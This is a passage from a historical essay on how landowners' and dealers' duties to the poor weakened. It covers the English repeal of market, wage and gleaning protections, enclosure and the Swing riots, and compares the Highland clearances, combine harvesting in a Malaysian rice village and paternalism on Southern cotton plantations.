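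English mortality figures seem at first to support Smith. E. A. Wrigley and R. S. Schofield found in *The Population History of England* (1981), using the registers of 404 parishes, that high prices had only a weak effect on national mortality and that this effect had faded by the later eighteenth century. England's internal grain trade was by then among the freest in Europe.

The timing does not fit this explanation well, however. Morgan Kelly and Ó Gráda found in *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages* (2014) that the link between bad harvests and deaths had already weakened considerably by 1650, although it lasted for another century in London. Smith attributed all the legal freedom that inland dealers had ever enjoyed to an act of 1663, which came too late to explain the change outside London. Kelly and Ó Gráda note that the link weakened, both in London and elsewhere,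 when regular poor relief arrived. This suggests that relief helped, but farming and transport were improving too, and a national average can hide deaths in remote districts. Relief paid in money would also have done little good unless dealers had brought grain for the poor to buy.

### Whether Smith took morality out of economics

Thompson wrote that the new political economy involved a "de-moralizing" of the theory of trade, a word that provoked a long quarrel. A. W. Coats, a historian of economic thought, replied in 1972 that Smith's economics rested on the moral philosophy of the Enlightenment, and reminded Thompson that Smith had written *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Thompson answered that farmers and dealers could still use a theory meant to make food cheap as an excuse for profiteering.

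Elizabeth Fox-Genovese thought Thompson romanticised the paternalists. She argued that market society had brought horrors, but also freedom of choice, the right to better oneself and eventually a chance to take part in politics. Thompson did not dispute these gains, but his subject was how markets distributed food in a dearth. Her point still matters for judging the older system as a whole, because a labourer who relied on a squire's kindness in bad years had to defer to him in good ones.

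Istvan Hont and Michael Ignatieff made the most detailed criticism in 1983. They argued that paternalists and political economists both wanted the poor to have enough to eat but disagreed about how to achieve it. Political economists also disagreed among themselves. Sir James Steuart, for example, had proposed public granaries that would sell grain in times of dearth. Hont and Ignatieff thought that Smith was responding mainly to the French debates of the 1760s rather than to British crowds.

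Thompson replied that he had written about crowds, not philosophers. He also noted that Smith argued almost entirely from English laws and practices, and that Smith said he held his free-trade views by 1749, long before he went to Paris. This part of the dispute has little bearing on whether the theory left out moral duties, since Smith could have left them out whether he was responding to England or France.

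A more important disagreement is over what Smith would have allowed in a famine. He wrote that stopping a farmer from sending his goods to the best market sacrificed justice to public utility, and was pardonable "only in cases of the most urgent necessity". Hont and Ignatieff concluded that the Digression was about dearth, and that different rules applied in a famine. Thompson called the passage a brief saving clause followed by silence. Thompson's reading is more convincing, because Smith was discussing export bans at that point and said nothing about price limits or forced sales. But Smith did not argue against poor relief in the Digression either, so it does not commit him to Burke's view that the state should leave the hungry to private charity.

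Dixon and Wilson (2004), in *Political Economy and the Historians*, develop Coats's criticism. They think Thompson mistook a new kind of morality for an absence of morality. They argue that political economists and many radicals hoped to make society more moral by freeing people from aristocratic control to direct their own lives. Thomas Paine, the radical author of *Rights of Man*, supported both commerce and the poor.

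They are probably right about what the political economists hoped for. But Thompson's claim was also about what people in the grain trade owed to others, and that did change. Under the old market rules, a farmer who sold his whole crop to a dealer at the barn door wronged his poorer neighbours, whereas Smith held that he wronged nobody and probably helped to feed them. His neighbours could still ask him for charity in a bad year, but they no longer had grounds to complain about how he sold his corn.

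## How legal protection and customary claims were removed

Parliament and the courts removed most of the poor's old legal protections between 1772 and 1844. No government planned this as a whole, and the people responsible changed from one measure to the next.

### The trading offences

In 1772 Parliament repealed the statutes against forestalling, regrating and engrossing, explaining in the preamble that restraints on dealing in corn, flour and cattle discouraged farmers from producing them and so raised their prices. In *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century*, Thompson treated the repeal as a victory for free trade, won after five years of argument and four years before Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*. The repeal came seventeen years before the French Revolution, so fear of revolution cannot explain it. Members did remember the riots of 1766, but fear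 of more riots would have been a good reason to keep the laws, since the crowds wanted them enforced.

The repealing act was badly drafted. It removed the statutes but left the common law, the rules that judges had built up from custom and earlier decisions. The 1780 edition of Burn's *Justice*, a standard handbook for magistrates, still listed it as a crime to raise prices by spreading false rumours, or by buying goods and reselling them in the same market. In the dearth of 1795 Lord Kenyon, the chief justice, told a grand jury in Shropshire that this was still a crime. He called the offence "co-eval with the constitution", but declined to say whether Parliament had been wise to repeal the old act.

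Kenyon applied this view in July 1800, when he tried John Rusby, a corn factor, before a special jury at Guildhall in London. Rusby had bought ninety quarters of oats at the Corn Exchange the previous November, at 41s a quarter, and resold thirty of them the same day at 44s, making £4 10s on the resale. Kenyon told the jury he wished Adam Smith had lived to hear the evidence, and they convicted Rusby.

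Accounts of the trial found a ready market. A barrister took it down in shorthand for the 34-page *The trial at large of John Rusby, corn-factor, for regrating corn*. A shorter pamphlet, *The trial of J. Rushby*, advertised on its title page the speech in which Kenyon deplored the situation of the poor. But Kenyon's fellow judges later split evenly on whether regrating was still a crime, and the court never sentenced Rusby.

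Waddington, the hop merchant, traded on a much larger scale. Prosecutors accused him of telling growers and dealers at Worcester in March 1800 that hops were about to run out, to make them hold back their stock. Better Beer Blog's *Another Georgian Ruling On The English Law Of Hops*, which quotes the law report, puts his holdings at 500 tons and says he hoped to push the price from £11 a hundredweight to £20. His stock was worth £110,000 at the lower price, and the rise would have added £90,000. The court fined him £500, less than half of one per cent of the hops' value at the lower price, and imprisoned him for a month.

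Much of the evidence against Waddington concerned his bargains with planters for hops still growing. Such bargains were common in Kent, and some witnesses said farmers could hardly afford to grow such an expensive crop without them. The judges still held that creating an artificial scarcity was a crime. Smith's defence of dealers is weaker for hops than for corn. He thought no group of merchants could buy up a large country's grain, but hops grew in only a few counties, and one man with enough credit could control a good part of the supply.

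Kenyon died in 1802, and educated opinion moved away from him. Knight, in *London, Volume 3* (1842), recalled that all classes had loudly echoed Kenyon's attacks on corn dealers, and claimed that such prejudices had since disappeared entirely. Knight was enthusiastic about the corn trade and probably exaggerated. Parliament abolished the common-law offences in 1844.

### Portland's letters

The home secretary defended dealers while Kenyon was pursuing them. In September 1800 a crowd at Oxford brought some hampers of butter into the market, sold the butter at a shilling a pound and gave the money to the owner. Cavalry then rode into the city at the request of the university's vice-chancellor. The town clerk protested to the government on behalf of the mayor and magistrates. He wrote that people had shown no sign of rioting, unless the sale of the butter counted, and that the magistrates were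 suppressing forestallers, whom they blamed for the high prices.

The duke of Portland, the home secretary, replied with a rebuke. He called the sale "a violent and unjustifiable attack on property" and said that the magistrates should have arrested the culprits at once. In a private letter he referred to "your foolish Corporation". A few weeks later he told the vice-chancellor that so-called engrossers were really the "purveyors and provident Stewards of the Public".

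Portland objected to peaceful price cuts as well. In April 1801 he wrote to Earl Mount Edgcumbe about some Cornish farmers who had agreed to supply the markets at reduced prices. The agreement was supposed to be voluntary, but he had heard that the county authorities had pressured the farmers. He argued that it would make the distress worse by keeping capital out of farming. He even discouraged generous subscriptions for cheap corn, arguing that they used up stocks too quickly.

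Thompson attributed this new firmness to fear of revolution, the part-time Volunteers and political economy. Fear alone could have led ministers to side with either the crowds or the dealers. Kenyon had no sympathy for revolutionaries, and in 1792 he presided when a jury convicted Thomas Paine in absentia of seditious libel. Yet he wanted to punish dealers, and Oxford's magistrates seem to have hoped that doing so would keep the city quiet. Portland saw the same danger but sided with the dealers because he believed lower prices would worsen shortages. Burke's memorandum on scarcity, which Thompson thought had influenced both Pitt and Portland, probably strengthened this belief.

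The Volunteers made Portland's policy easier to carry out. In 1773, three hundred tin miners had besieged the mayor of Penryn in Cornwall, and he let them have corn for a third less than its owners had paid. With Volunteers to defend him, he might not have had to agree. But the Volunteers were local men who also had to buy bread, and in Devon in 1801 some of them sided with the crowds. Regular soldiers could be worse than the rioters. In 1800 the people of Sunderland, led by their rector, begged the government to remove the 68th Regiment because its men were robbing and beating them in the streets.

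Local practice changed more slowly than government policy. In March 1801 a crowd at Exeter demanded wheat at 10s a bushel. The gentlemen and farmers replied that they would refuse any price the crowd named, because they rejected the principle of fixing a price. The farmers then agreed among themselves to sell at 12s, with a share for every household according to its size. Some landowners near Exeter threatened not to renew the leases of tenants who kept their corn from market, and the earl of Warwick rode around his estates giving similar orders.

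Ideas therefore seem to explain why the government changed direction, and new forces explain how firmly it could act. Neither had fully taken hold in the south-west by 1801. Thompson added that falling wheat prices after the wars eased the change, because people had less reason to set prices when bread was cheaper.

### The assize of bread

The controls on bakers disappeared in stages. In 1815 Parliament abolished London's assize, both in the City and in the surrounding area up to ten miles from the Royal Exchange, although Past Tense (2020), a radical history blog, lists London among the places that were abandoning it by 1800.

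According to Hansard's report of 27 June 1815, Frankland Lewis, who proposed the repeal, explained how a maximum price could make bread more expensive. Witnesses had told his committee that no respectable baker would charge less than the official price, because customers assumed that cheaper bread was bad. Many bakers were poor and bought flour on long credit from a mealman, and the price they agreed for the flour determined the official price of the loaf.

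John Calcraft, another MP, observed that the law did not stop any baker from selling for less. Alderman Atkins, from the City, defended a system that had lasted 700 years. He said that candle-makers, who had no assize, settled prices among themselves, and asked whether it would be better for magistrates to set them. Lewis replied that Atkins had recently been telling people that bread must cost 16d a loaf if wheat reached 80s a quarter. At that price, £4 worth of wheat would become £7 14s worth of bread. Lewis treated this as proof of how much bakers made under the assize, although the extra £3 14s also had to cover milling, fuel and wages.

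In March 1815, Parliament passed a Corn Law that banned wheat imports until the English price reached 80s a quarter. MPs acting only on a belief in free markets would have rejected it. Most of them were landowners, and they introduced this control to the benefit of wheat growers while removing one that was meant to help people who bought bread.

The assize lasted longer outside London, and Ballard found that Oxford was still setting one after August 1817. For places that did not set an assize, the *Act of Parliament 1819 to regulate the making and sale of bread* listed the permitted ingredients and banned alum, which bakers used to whiten loaves. An act of 1836 ended the assize in the rest of the country. The law still protected customers against bad bread and short weight, but it no longer limited the price.

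### Wages and apprenticeship

Under the Statute of Artificers of 1563, justices had to set wages every year, and nobody could practise a listed trade without serving a seven-year apprenticeship. At first the wage rates were mainly maximums, but an act of 1604 also made them minimums for cloth workers. By 1800 few justices still set wages, but the law mattered because workers could ask them to start again.

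In 1812 weavers in Glasgow asked magistrates to approve their proposed wage rates under Scottish laws similar to England's. The magistrates found the rates reasonable, but employers refused to pay them. The weavers went on strike, and the authorities arrested their leaders. In 1813 Parliament repealed magistrates' power to set wages in both England and Scotland. It ended compulsory apprenticeship the following year, although about 300,000 people had signed petitions to keep it and about 2,000 had signed against it.

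Repeal did not harm every worker, because apprenticeship had protected the wages of men who had served their time partly by keeping women and untrained men out of their trades. But workers lost their claim to have a magistrate set a fair wage while they were still banned from combining to demand higher pay, which was illegal from 1799 to 1824.

Employers were also challenging customs that no statute mentioned. In 1805, as Thompson recounts in the introduction to *Customs in Common*, London printers complained that their employers were "disputing or denying custom" and refusing to follow precedents, which had been the journeymen's only guide. In the eighteenth century, a local custom that people had followed for long enough could have the force of law unless a statute overrode it, even if it was recorded only in old people's memories.

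### Gleaning

The poor claimed a customary right to glean, or collect grain left in the fields after the harvest. In 1787 Mary Houghton gleaned on James Steel's land at Timworth in Suffolk without his permission, and he sued her and her husband for trespass. The Court of Common Pleas decided in his favour in 1788 by three judges to one. Lord Loughborough, who presided, thought a right to glean was inconsistent with the exclusive enjoyment that property implied. The dissenting judge, Sir Henry Gould, relied on the law of Moses, which tells farmers to leave gleanings for the poor, and on earlier legal writers who had accepted the custom.

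The historian Peter King found that gleaning remained widespread well into the nineteenth century despite the decision. Farmers who tried to stop it faced crowds of angry women, and few wanted the trouble or expense of suing people who had no money. But gleaning was now a favour from the farmer, who could exclude anyone who had annoyed him.

King's estimates suggest gleaning could bring in about a tenth of a labouring family's yearly income. The value of the gleaned grain depended on the price of wheat. The table assumes that a family gleaned five bushels and that the father earned 8s a week, a common wage for a southern farm labourer in the 1790s. It uses an ordinary wheat price for the early 1790s and the average price for 1801.

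| | Ordinary year | 1801 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat, per bushel | 6s | 15s |
| Value of five bushels | 30s | 75s |
| Weeks of the father's wages | 3.75 | 9.4 |

If five people each ate eight bushels a year, the gleanings would feed them for six and a half weeks in either year. Gleaning therefore protected a family against high prices in a way that money wages did not. A poor harvest might leave less grain to collect, but the family would still have some bread they did not have to buy.

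### Common land

Common rights allowed people to use land that belonged to someone else, for example to graze a cow or cut fuel. The main owners in a parish could ask Parliament for an act to enclose its commons and open fields. Commissioners then divided the land into separate private holdings. They gave plots to people who could prove a legal right, usually one attached to a property, and ignored those whose only claim was long use. A tenant whose cottage carried a right usually lost it to his landlord. Small owners got plots, but they had to fence them and pay part of the legal costs, and many sold their land. From the mid-eighteenth century to the mid-nineteenth, Parliament enclosed about a fifth of England.

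A cow was the most valuable thing a labourer could keep on a common. Jeanette Neeson calculated in *Commoners* (1993) that the milk from even a poor cow was worth about half a labourer's annual wage. For a labourer earning 8s a week, or £20 16s a year, that was more than £10. Commons also provided fuel, and David Davies, who collected labourers' budgets, reckoned that a man could cut enough in about a week to last his family all year.

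Arthur Young had campaigned for enclosure for decades, but in 1801 he concluded that nineteen out of twenty enclosure acts had hurt the poor. He imagined a poor man responding to praise of Parliament by saying, "I had a cow, and an act of Parliament has taken it from me."

It is unclear how many labourers had a cow to lose. Leigh Shaw-Taylor argued in 2001 that by the late eighteenth century few labourers in lowland England still kept cows on the commons, because most rented cottages without common rights or could not afford an animal. If he is right, more families lost fuel and grazing for a pig or some geese than lost a cow. Enclosure often created work in hedging and ditching, at least for a few years, but a family that had kept a cow could no longer fall back on its milk when the wages stopped.

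### Farm servants

For centuries, many young people spent the years between childhood and marriage as servants on farms. They hired themselves out for a year at a time, lived and ate in the farmer's house, and received a small wage. In *Servants in Husbandry in Early Modern England* (1981), Ann Kussmaul estimated that they made up between a third and a half of hired farm labour. By the middle of the nineteenth century, these servants had become rare in the south and east, although the system survived much longer in the north and west.

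A servant who lived in the farmhouse was protected from dearth. When bread doubled in price, a labourer might have to spend his whole wage on it, but the servant ate as before and the farmer bore the extra cost. A farmer with corn to sell could usually afford this, because high prices also brought him more for his crop.

Farmers had an obvious reason to stop boarding their servants. When corn was expensive, as it was for much of the wars with France, they could sell what the servants would have eaten and pay them in cash instead. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett asked why farmers no longer fed and lodged their workers, and answered, "Because they cannot keep them upon so little as they give them in wages".

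The poor law gave farmers another reason to avoid hiring servants by the year. An unmarried servant who completed a year's hiring gained a settlement, the right to poor relief in that parish, and farmers paid much of the local rate that funded it. Some therefore hired people for 51 weeks. Population growth also made it less risky to let workers go. The population of England and Wales grew from 8.9 million in 1801 to 13.9 million in 1831, and a farmer in the south could be fairly sure of finding men when he needed them.

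Workers hired by the week or day no longer ate at the farmer's table, and they lost their best claim to the cheap corn that some farmers still sold to workers hired by the year.

### The Swing riots

Farm labourers' demands were also changing. In 1816 crowds in East Anglia set the price of food, as their grandparents had done, but they also demanded a minimum wage. In 1830 labourers mainly demanded higher pay and the destruction of threshing machines.

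Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk and husk, had been the main winter work in the countryside. A machine driven by horses or water could do in weeks what had kept men busy with hand flails for months. Between the summers of 1830 and 1832, labourers broke these machines, burned farm property, drove out overseers of the poor and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) quotes the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, who counted 3,000 riots, the largest wave of unrest in England since 1700.

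Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements for farms to identify parishes with the machines, and found more riots there. This comparison could mislead, because farmers might have bought machines where labourers were already troublesome, or avoided buying them there for fear of arson.

They therefore used soil type to predict where farmers would have threshing machines. Heavy soils suited wheat, and the machines worked best on wheat. Unrest in 1830 could not have affected the soil, so if parishes with heavier soil had more machines and more riots, the machines were probably responsible. The results supported this. The effect of machines on rioting was smaller where labourers could find other work and larger where enclosure had already made them poorer.

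This method is weak because soil could affect riots in other ways. Wheat districts may have had more landless labourers, lower wages and less winter work even without machines. The estimated effect of machines would then include some unrest that came from wheat farming in general. But the rioters' choice of target and the finding about other jobs both support the main conclusion. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), which warns against seeing the outbreak as resistance to technology alone, Voth compared it to a wildfire.

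The enclosure result links the riots to the earlier losses. A family with a cow and its own fuel could get through a winter without threshing work more easily than one that lived entirely on wages.

The courts tried nearly 2,000 people. The government hanged nineteen and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Even so, many farmers had raised wages during the riots, and threshing machines were slow to return to some of the worst-affected districts. The labourers could still win concessions because no machine could yet bring in the harvest, and farmers needed all the workers they could find in August.

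Farmers needed labour, but they did not have to keep the same labourers all year. With a threshing machine, a farmer could do without most of his men in January, let the parish support them, and hire them or others in summer. So in the south of England, obligations to the poor weakened well before employers stopped depending on their work.

### Carlyle and Tocqueville

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle complained in *Chartism* (1839) that cash payment had replaced the old ties and become the "universal sole nexus of man to man". In *Past and Present* (1843) he imagined a rich mill-owner whose workers are starving. The mill-owner says that he hired them fairly in the market and paid them every sixpence he had agreed to, and asks what more he has to do with them.

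Carlyle contrasted the modern worker with Gurth, the swineherd in Walter Scott's novel *Ivanhoe*, who wears his master's brass collar but is sure of scraps from the pork he tends. The comparison does little to recommend the past, because Gurth is not free to leave. But Carlyle's mill-owner could answer that he had kept to his contract with his workers, and treat that as a complete defence. A farmer who ended a yearly hiring, or a dealer who sold corn for whatever it would fetch, could say much the same.

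Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat, wrote in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840) that law or custom had obliged landed aristocrats to help their servants in times of distress. The new aristocracy of manufacturers, he argued, impoverished its workers and then left them to public charity. A factory worker depended on employers in general but not on any particular one. Worker and employer had no connection outside work, so the employer did not promise to protect the worker, and the worker did not promise to defend the employer.

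England's history does not fit Tocqueville's division between land and industry very well. Landowners dominated the Parliament that repealed the market laws and enclosed the commons. A Suffolk farmer sued Mary Houghton, and farmers stopped feeding their workers at their own tables. Factories played no part in much of the countryside's move to cash payment.

His point about depending on no particular master is more useful, and it also applies to employers. By 1830 a farmer in southern England depended on labourers in general, but seldom on any one of them. He could let a man go hungry in winter without risking the next harvest, provided that his neighbours, the parish or the man's family kept enough labourers alive until August.

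## What landowners did once they no longer needed labour

In 1830 an English farmer could do without most of his men in winter, but he still needed them at harvest. Some landowners elsewhere came much closer to not needing the poor at all. They included proprietors in the western Highlands of Scotland after about 1820, cotton planters in the American South during the 1950s and 1960s, and large rice farmers in the Malaysian state of Kedah in the late 1970s. All of them had accepted some duties towards their workers. If they had done so mainly to secure labour, they should have dropped those duties once they could manage without it.

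### Land for service in the Highlands

Before the middle of the eighteenth century, a Highland chief gave his clansmen land and protection, and they fought for him in return. Devine (1987), a historian of Scotland, describes a widespread belief in a right to land. The right had no basis in law, but he suggests the belief may have grown out of this exchange. He also warns against idealising the old society, because the region was very poor and people often ran short of food.

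The chiefs' need for fighting men officially ended after the government defeated the Jacobite rising of 1745–6, an attempt to restore the Stuart kings. But landlords kept raising regiments for the British army from their estates, and promised land to men who enlisted. After 1800, tenants on several estates therefore believed they had earned their land by recent service.

Kelp gave landlords another reason to keep people. Workers made it by burning seaweed, and manufacturers used the alkali in it to make soap and glass. By 1815 the industry employed between 25,000 and 30,000 people in the western Highlands and islands. Landlords broke up farms that tenants had held jointly and gave each family a small separate plot, called a croft. Many crofts were too small to live on, so the crofters had to make kelp to pay their rent.

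Landlords also tried to stop their tenants from leaving. In 1803 Parliament set minimum standards for food and space on emigrant ships. According to the encyclopaedia article *Passenger Vessels Act 1803*, landlords who feared losing their tenants had lobbied hard for the law, and in some cases the fare to Canada rose from £3 or £4 to £10 or more.

The earl of Selkirk attacked the law in a book, one chapter of which is reproduced in Electric Scotland's *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands*. He reported that the Highland Society, whose members included many landowners, claimed credit for the law. He accepted that its members meant well, but accused them of making one-sided claims and recommending unjust measures. Selkirk was not neutral, because he was organising Highland settlements in Canada. Conditions on emigrant ships really were bad, but the law also suited kelp landlords very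 well, whatever they thought about the passengers.

Inland, landlords could earn more from sheep than from small tenants. Farmers reckoned that one shepherd could look after 600 sheep. Sutherland had about 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820, so about 217 shepherds could have managed the whole county's flock. Between about 1810 and 1825, the managers of the Sutherland estate moved 8,000 to 9,000 people out of the interior. They settled these people in fishing and manufacturing communities on the coast, where they expected them to be useful, rather than sending them abroad. Many eighteenth-century proprietors had also promoted fisheries and manufactures, as *Eighteenth Century Highland Landlords* recounts, and writers on the region thought that only new kinds of work could solve its problems.

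By the end of the 1820s, the new chemical industry and the end of the excise duty on salt had ruined the kelp trade. Fishing had stagnated and cattle prices had fallen, while the population continued to grow by about half a per cent a year. Landlords began trying to get rid of people they had earlier tried to keep. Between about 1840 and 1860, they often offered small tenants a choice between eviction alone and eviction with a paid passage to North America or Australia.

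Many estates had been sold by then, so part of the change may have come from new owners with less feeling for the old ties. But families that kept their land also began to act differently. The Macdonalds of Skye and North Uist had made large profits from kelp, and around 1800 they wanted to keep their tenants. In 1849 Lord Macdonald, who was heavily in debt, set out to evict about 600 people from Sollas in North Uist and send them to Canada.

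Devine also attributes the removals to landlords' fear of the cost of feeding people in bad years. This fear is hard to separate from the loss of useful work, because a family that no longer earned anything from kelp was worth less to its landlord and more likely to need his help.

### The Highland famine

In 1846 blight destroyed the potatoes that most crofters lived on, and it kept returning for a decade. Landlords already had little use for the crofters' labour, so they had little to gain by keeping them alive and on the estate.

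Many landowners helped the poor anyway. Elizabeth Grant, a diarist who had grown up on a Highland estate, was living on her small estate in Ireland during the famine there. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Memoirs shed light on Irish famine*, she noted that landlords organised much of the relief in the Highlands and were keen to protect their tenants. She may have been inclined to think well of her old neighbours, but some landlords did spend heavily. Norman MacLeod of Dunvegan, in Skye, fed thousands of people, ruined himself and went to London to work as a clerk. Sir James Matheson, who had made a fortune trading opium and other goods in China, bought the island of Lewis in 1844 and spent more than £100,000 on improvements there between 1845 and 1850, far more than the estate earned.

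Colonel John Gordon of Cluny, one of the richest men in Scotland, behaved very differently. He owned Barra and South Uist, and pressed the parish board on Barra to refuse people relief. Between 1848 and 1851 he shipped well over 2,000 of his tenants to Canada, and many of them arrived destitute. Devine lists the refusal of famine relief among the methods landlords used to clear their land.

Conscience and family tradition probably help explain why MacLeod did so much more than Gordon, since neither the need for labour nor wealth can. The government also pressed landlords to take responsibility for their tenants and offered landlords loans for drainage work that would provide employment, although few took these up quickly. From early 1847 a charitable board ran much of the relief. Far fewer people died than in Ireland, partly because the number who needed food was much smaller.

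Even generous landlords seldom agreed to support their tenants indefinitely. Matheson paid for more than 2,300 people to leave Lewis for Canada between 1851 and 1855, and his manager picked many of them because they were behind with their rent. Devine estimates that landlords and charities helped about 16,000 people emigrate during the famine. Some of these people would otherwise have been evicted without a passage. Fifty years earlier, landlords had lobbied for a law that more than doubled the fare to Canada, which some landlords now paid for their tenants.

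The crofters could do little to resist. Most held their land from year to year, and on some estates between a third and a half of the people were subtenants who paid no rent directly to the landlord. A landlord needed only a writ from the local sheriff court to evict them. People at Sollas threw stones at the police, but Devine finds that effective and lasting protest was rare before 1860.

In the 1880s, crofters in Skye and elsewhere withheld rent and occupied land, and the government sent police and marines against them. Many crofters gained the vote in 1884, and two years later Parliament passed an act giving crofters secure possession of their land. Devine attributes the act partly to growing public sympathy. Landlords didn't need the crofters' labour any more than they had in 1850, so the crofters owed this protection to politics rather than to their value as workers.

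### Rice farming in Kedah

James Scott, whose earlier book traced the subsistence norm to memories of famine, later watched rich farmers stop needing their poor neighbours' labour. *Weapons of the Weak* (Scott, 1985) describes a rice village of about seventy households on the Muda plain in Kedah. Scott lived there for fourteen months between 1978 and 1980 and gave it the pseudonym Sedaka.

Rice has to be transplanted and harvested in short bursts, and a large farmer could not do this with his family alone, so he had good reason to keep workers loyal. He might pay part of their wages months in advance, when their own rice was running out, and feed them while they transplanted. After the harvest he might give them extra rice as *zakat peribadi*, a private form of the Muslim tithe. Well-off families also invited the poor to feasts, which were almost the only times the poor ate meat. Most landlords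 collected rent after the harvest and reduced it if the crop was bad.

An irrigation scheme allowed farmers in Sedaka to grow two crops a year from 1972, which gave labourers twice as many harvests to work on. The government had also restricted migrant workers from Thailand. The cost of cutting and threshing a relong (0.71 acres) of rice rose from about M$28 (Malaysian dollars) in 1971 to M$60 in 1976. Consumer prices rose by 44 per cent over the same period, so the real cost went up by about half. Poor families rebuilt their houses and held feasts that they could not have afforded before.

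Higher wages and two harvests a year also made combine harvesters profitable. These cost nearly M$200,000 each, and syndicates of businessmen hired them out to farmers. People harvested almost all of the plain's rice by hand in 1975, but by 1980 machines harvested about 80 per cent of it.

Scott estimated how much labourers lost in wages from the share of paid work that harvesting machines replaced. Cutting and threshing made up about 55 per cent of the main paid work in rice growing. If machines did 80 per cent of this, labourers lost 44 per cent of their rice wages. A household with a small farm that had earned M$350 a year in wages would then earn M$196. This reduced a small tenant's net income by about 15 per cent and a small owner's by 11 per cent. Landless labourers lost a far larger share of their income, because they had little else to live on. Pak Yah, who had nine children at home,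 used to earn as much as M$1,400 with his wife and older children from harvest work. By the time of Scott's visit, they earned about M$800.

Better-off farmers cut back other help at about the same time.

| Practice in Sedaka | Before the combines | By 1979–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for transplanting a relong | M$35 and a full midday meal | M$35 without food, or M$32 with a little |
| Wages in advance | Common, at a discount of up to 30 per cent | Almost all farmers had stopped |
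| Extra rice for harvest workers | Widespread | Rare |
| Gleaning | At least 14 families | Almost impossible after a machine harvest |
| Rich families' feasts | Sometimes two nights, with beef | Usually an afternoon, with chicken |

The gifts of rice had never been large. Scott estimated the whole village's *zakat peribadi* at about 110 sacks, less than 2.5 per cent of an average harvest. Most of it went to religious teachers and the mosque or prayer house, and no more than 40 sacks went to workers, poor relatives and neighbours. At M$35 a sack, their share was worth at most M$1,400. Pak Yah's family alone had lost M$600 in wages. The poor resented the loss of gifts as much for the insult as for the rice. When Hamzah, a poor man with a good reputation, asked for help with his mother's funeral, his frequent employer Haji Kadir, the richest man in the village, gave him nothing.

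Scott's best evidence that the gifts depended on labour comes from the irrigated harvest of 1979. Flooding kept the machines out of some fields, so farmers needed more hand labour. Pak Yah and another labourer each received three or four sacks that season, all from farmers whose rice they had threshed. A landless man nicknamed Mat "halus" said that the rich used to give rice so that workers would come when they called. "Now we go even without zakat peribadi because we need the work," he said.

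Landlords were withdrawing some of the old protection against bad harvests well before the combines arrived. By 1979 almost half of Sedaka's tenants were paying rent before planting, and most of this change had happened in the first two years of double-cropping, when labour was scarce and wages were rising. Tenants had more money after the first good harvests, so landlords could ask for rent sooner. Some landlords went further and leased their land for several years to whoever could pay the whole rent at once. Four villagers lost land because they could not raise the money.

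### How the poor of Sedaka answered

The poor appealed to the duties that rich farmers had once accepted. They blamed the local farmers who hired the machines more than the government that had encouraged their use or the mostly Chinese businessmen who owned them. Scott thinks this was because the poor expected nothing from strangers but thought a Malay neighbour could feel shame. They called the rich stingy, and some said that illness and accidents were God's punishment for meanness.

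Rich farmers did not deny that they should care about the poor, but claimed that there was a labour shortage, that the poor were lazy, or that nobody in the village was really in need. Haji Salim, the richest man in the area, asked why he should give rice to people who grew it themselves, though some of them farmed only a single relong. His answer suggests that rich farmers still believed they had a duty to help, but could easily avoid it once they had nothing to lose by refusing.

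As Scott points out, the poor remembered the gifts and flexible rents more than the debts through which rich families had acquired much of their land. Even poor families now usually had enough rice, and infant mortality in the Muda region fell by nearly half between 1970 and 1976. The rich withdrew their help from people who were poor and humiliated but not starving, so Sedaka does not show what they would have done in a famine.

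Women tried to use the bargaining power they had left. Machines could harvest rice but not transplant it, and in 1977 three of the village's five transplanting gangs planned to boycott farmers who had hired combines. They said they were busy, never openly refusing to work, and kept the farmers waiting for more than two weeks while the seedlings grew too old. When six farmers with nearly 100 relong between them arranged to bring in workers from outside, the women gave in at once. They later found that they had transplanted rice for at least one farmer elsewhere whose local workers were refusing to do it.

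Other people damaged the machines by putting sand in fuel tanks, and near Tokai, a few miles from Sedaka, a group of men ordered a watchman off a combine and burned it. In Permatang Buluh, twelve miles to the north, the poor kept combines out for three seasons. A small tenant told Scott that the large farmers had been afraid, and mentioned gleaming machetes. But combines were in use there too by the time Scott visited.

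Some villagers went on helping the poor. Villagers named seven or eight farmers who still hired local workers to harvest by hand. Abdul Rahman, who owned 16.5 relong, gave away more than eight sacks of rice and still held large feasts, although he had begun sowing some of his land directly, which put transplanters out of work. Bakri, a tenant, and Rosni, a widow, were much poorer but gave away six sacks each. Landlords also still charged close relatives much less than strangers, and 42 per cent of tenants rented from their parents or grandparents on easy terms.

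Scott judged that neither the state nor the large farmers needed the poorest two-thirds of the region's people to produce rice, but the governing party, UMNO, still needed their votes because it relied on rural Malays. When drought forced the cancellation of an entire crop in 1978, an election year, the government paid people to clear canals. Many earned as much as M$80 for two days of light work. The party's help went mainly to its own supporters.

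### Cotton planters in the American South

After the Civil War, many Black families in the cotton districts worked as sharecroppers, farming a planter's land in return for part of the crop. A planter might supply them with food on credit until the harvest, pay a doctor's bill or speak up for a man in court. The economic historians Alston and Ferrie (1999) describe this as an exchange in which workers gave "good and faithful" labour and received help in kind, most importantly protection from violence.

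Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, argue that paternalism saved planters money. Supervising people scattered over a large plantation was expensive, and so was finding new workers mid-season. A family that depended on the planter's goodwill was more likely to stay and to work carefully without being watched.

Workers needed a planter's protection because the law gave them so little. By the early twentieth century, Southern states had taken the vote away from most Black men, and nearly all sheriffs, judges and jurors were white. Mobs lynched more than 3,000 Black people between the 1880s and the 1960s. Planters belonged to the class that upheld this system, so a planter who protected a worker from a mob or the police was reducing a danger that people like him had helped create. He could also withdraw his protection whenever he liked.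 Some planters used debts and vagrancy laws to keep workers from leaving. The decline of this paternalism could therefore leave workers better off, as long as they gained legal rights or better jobs.

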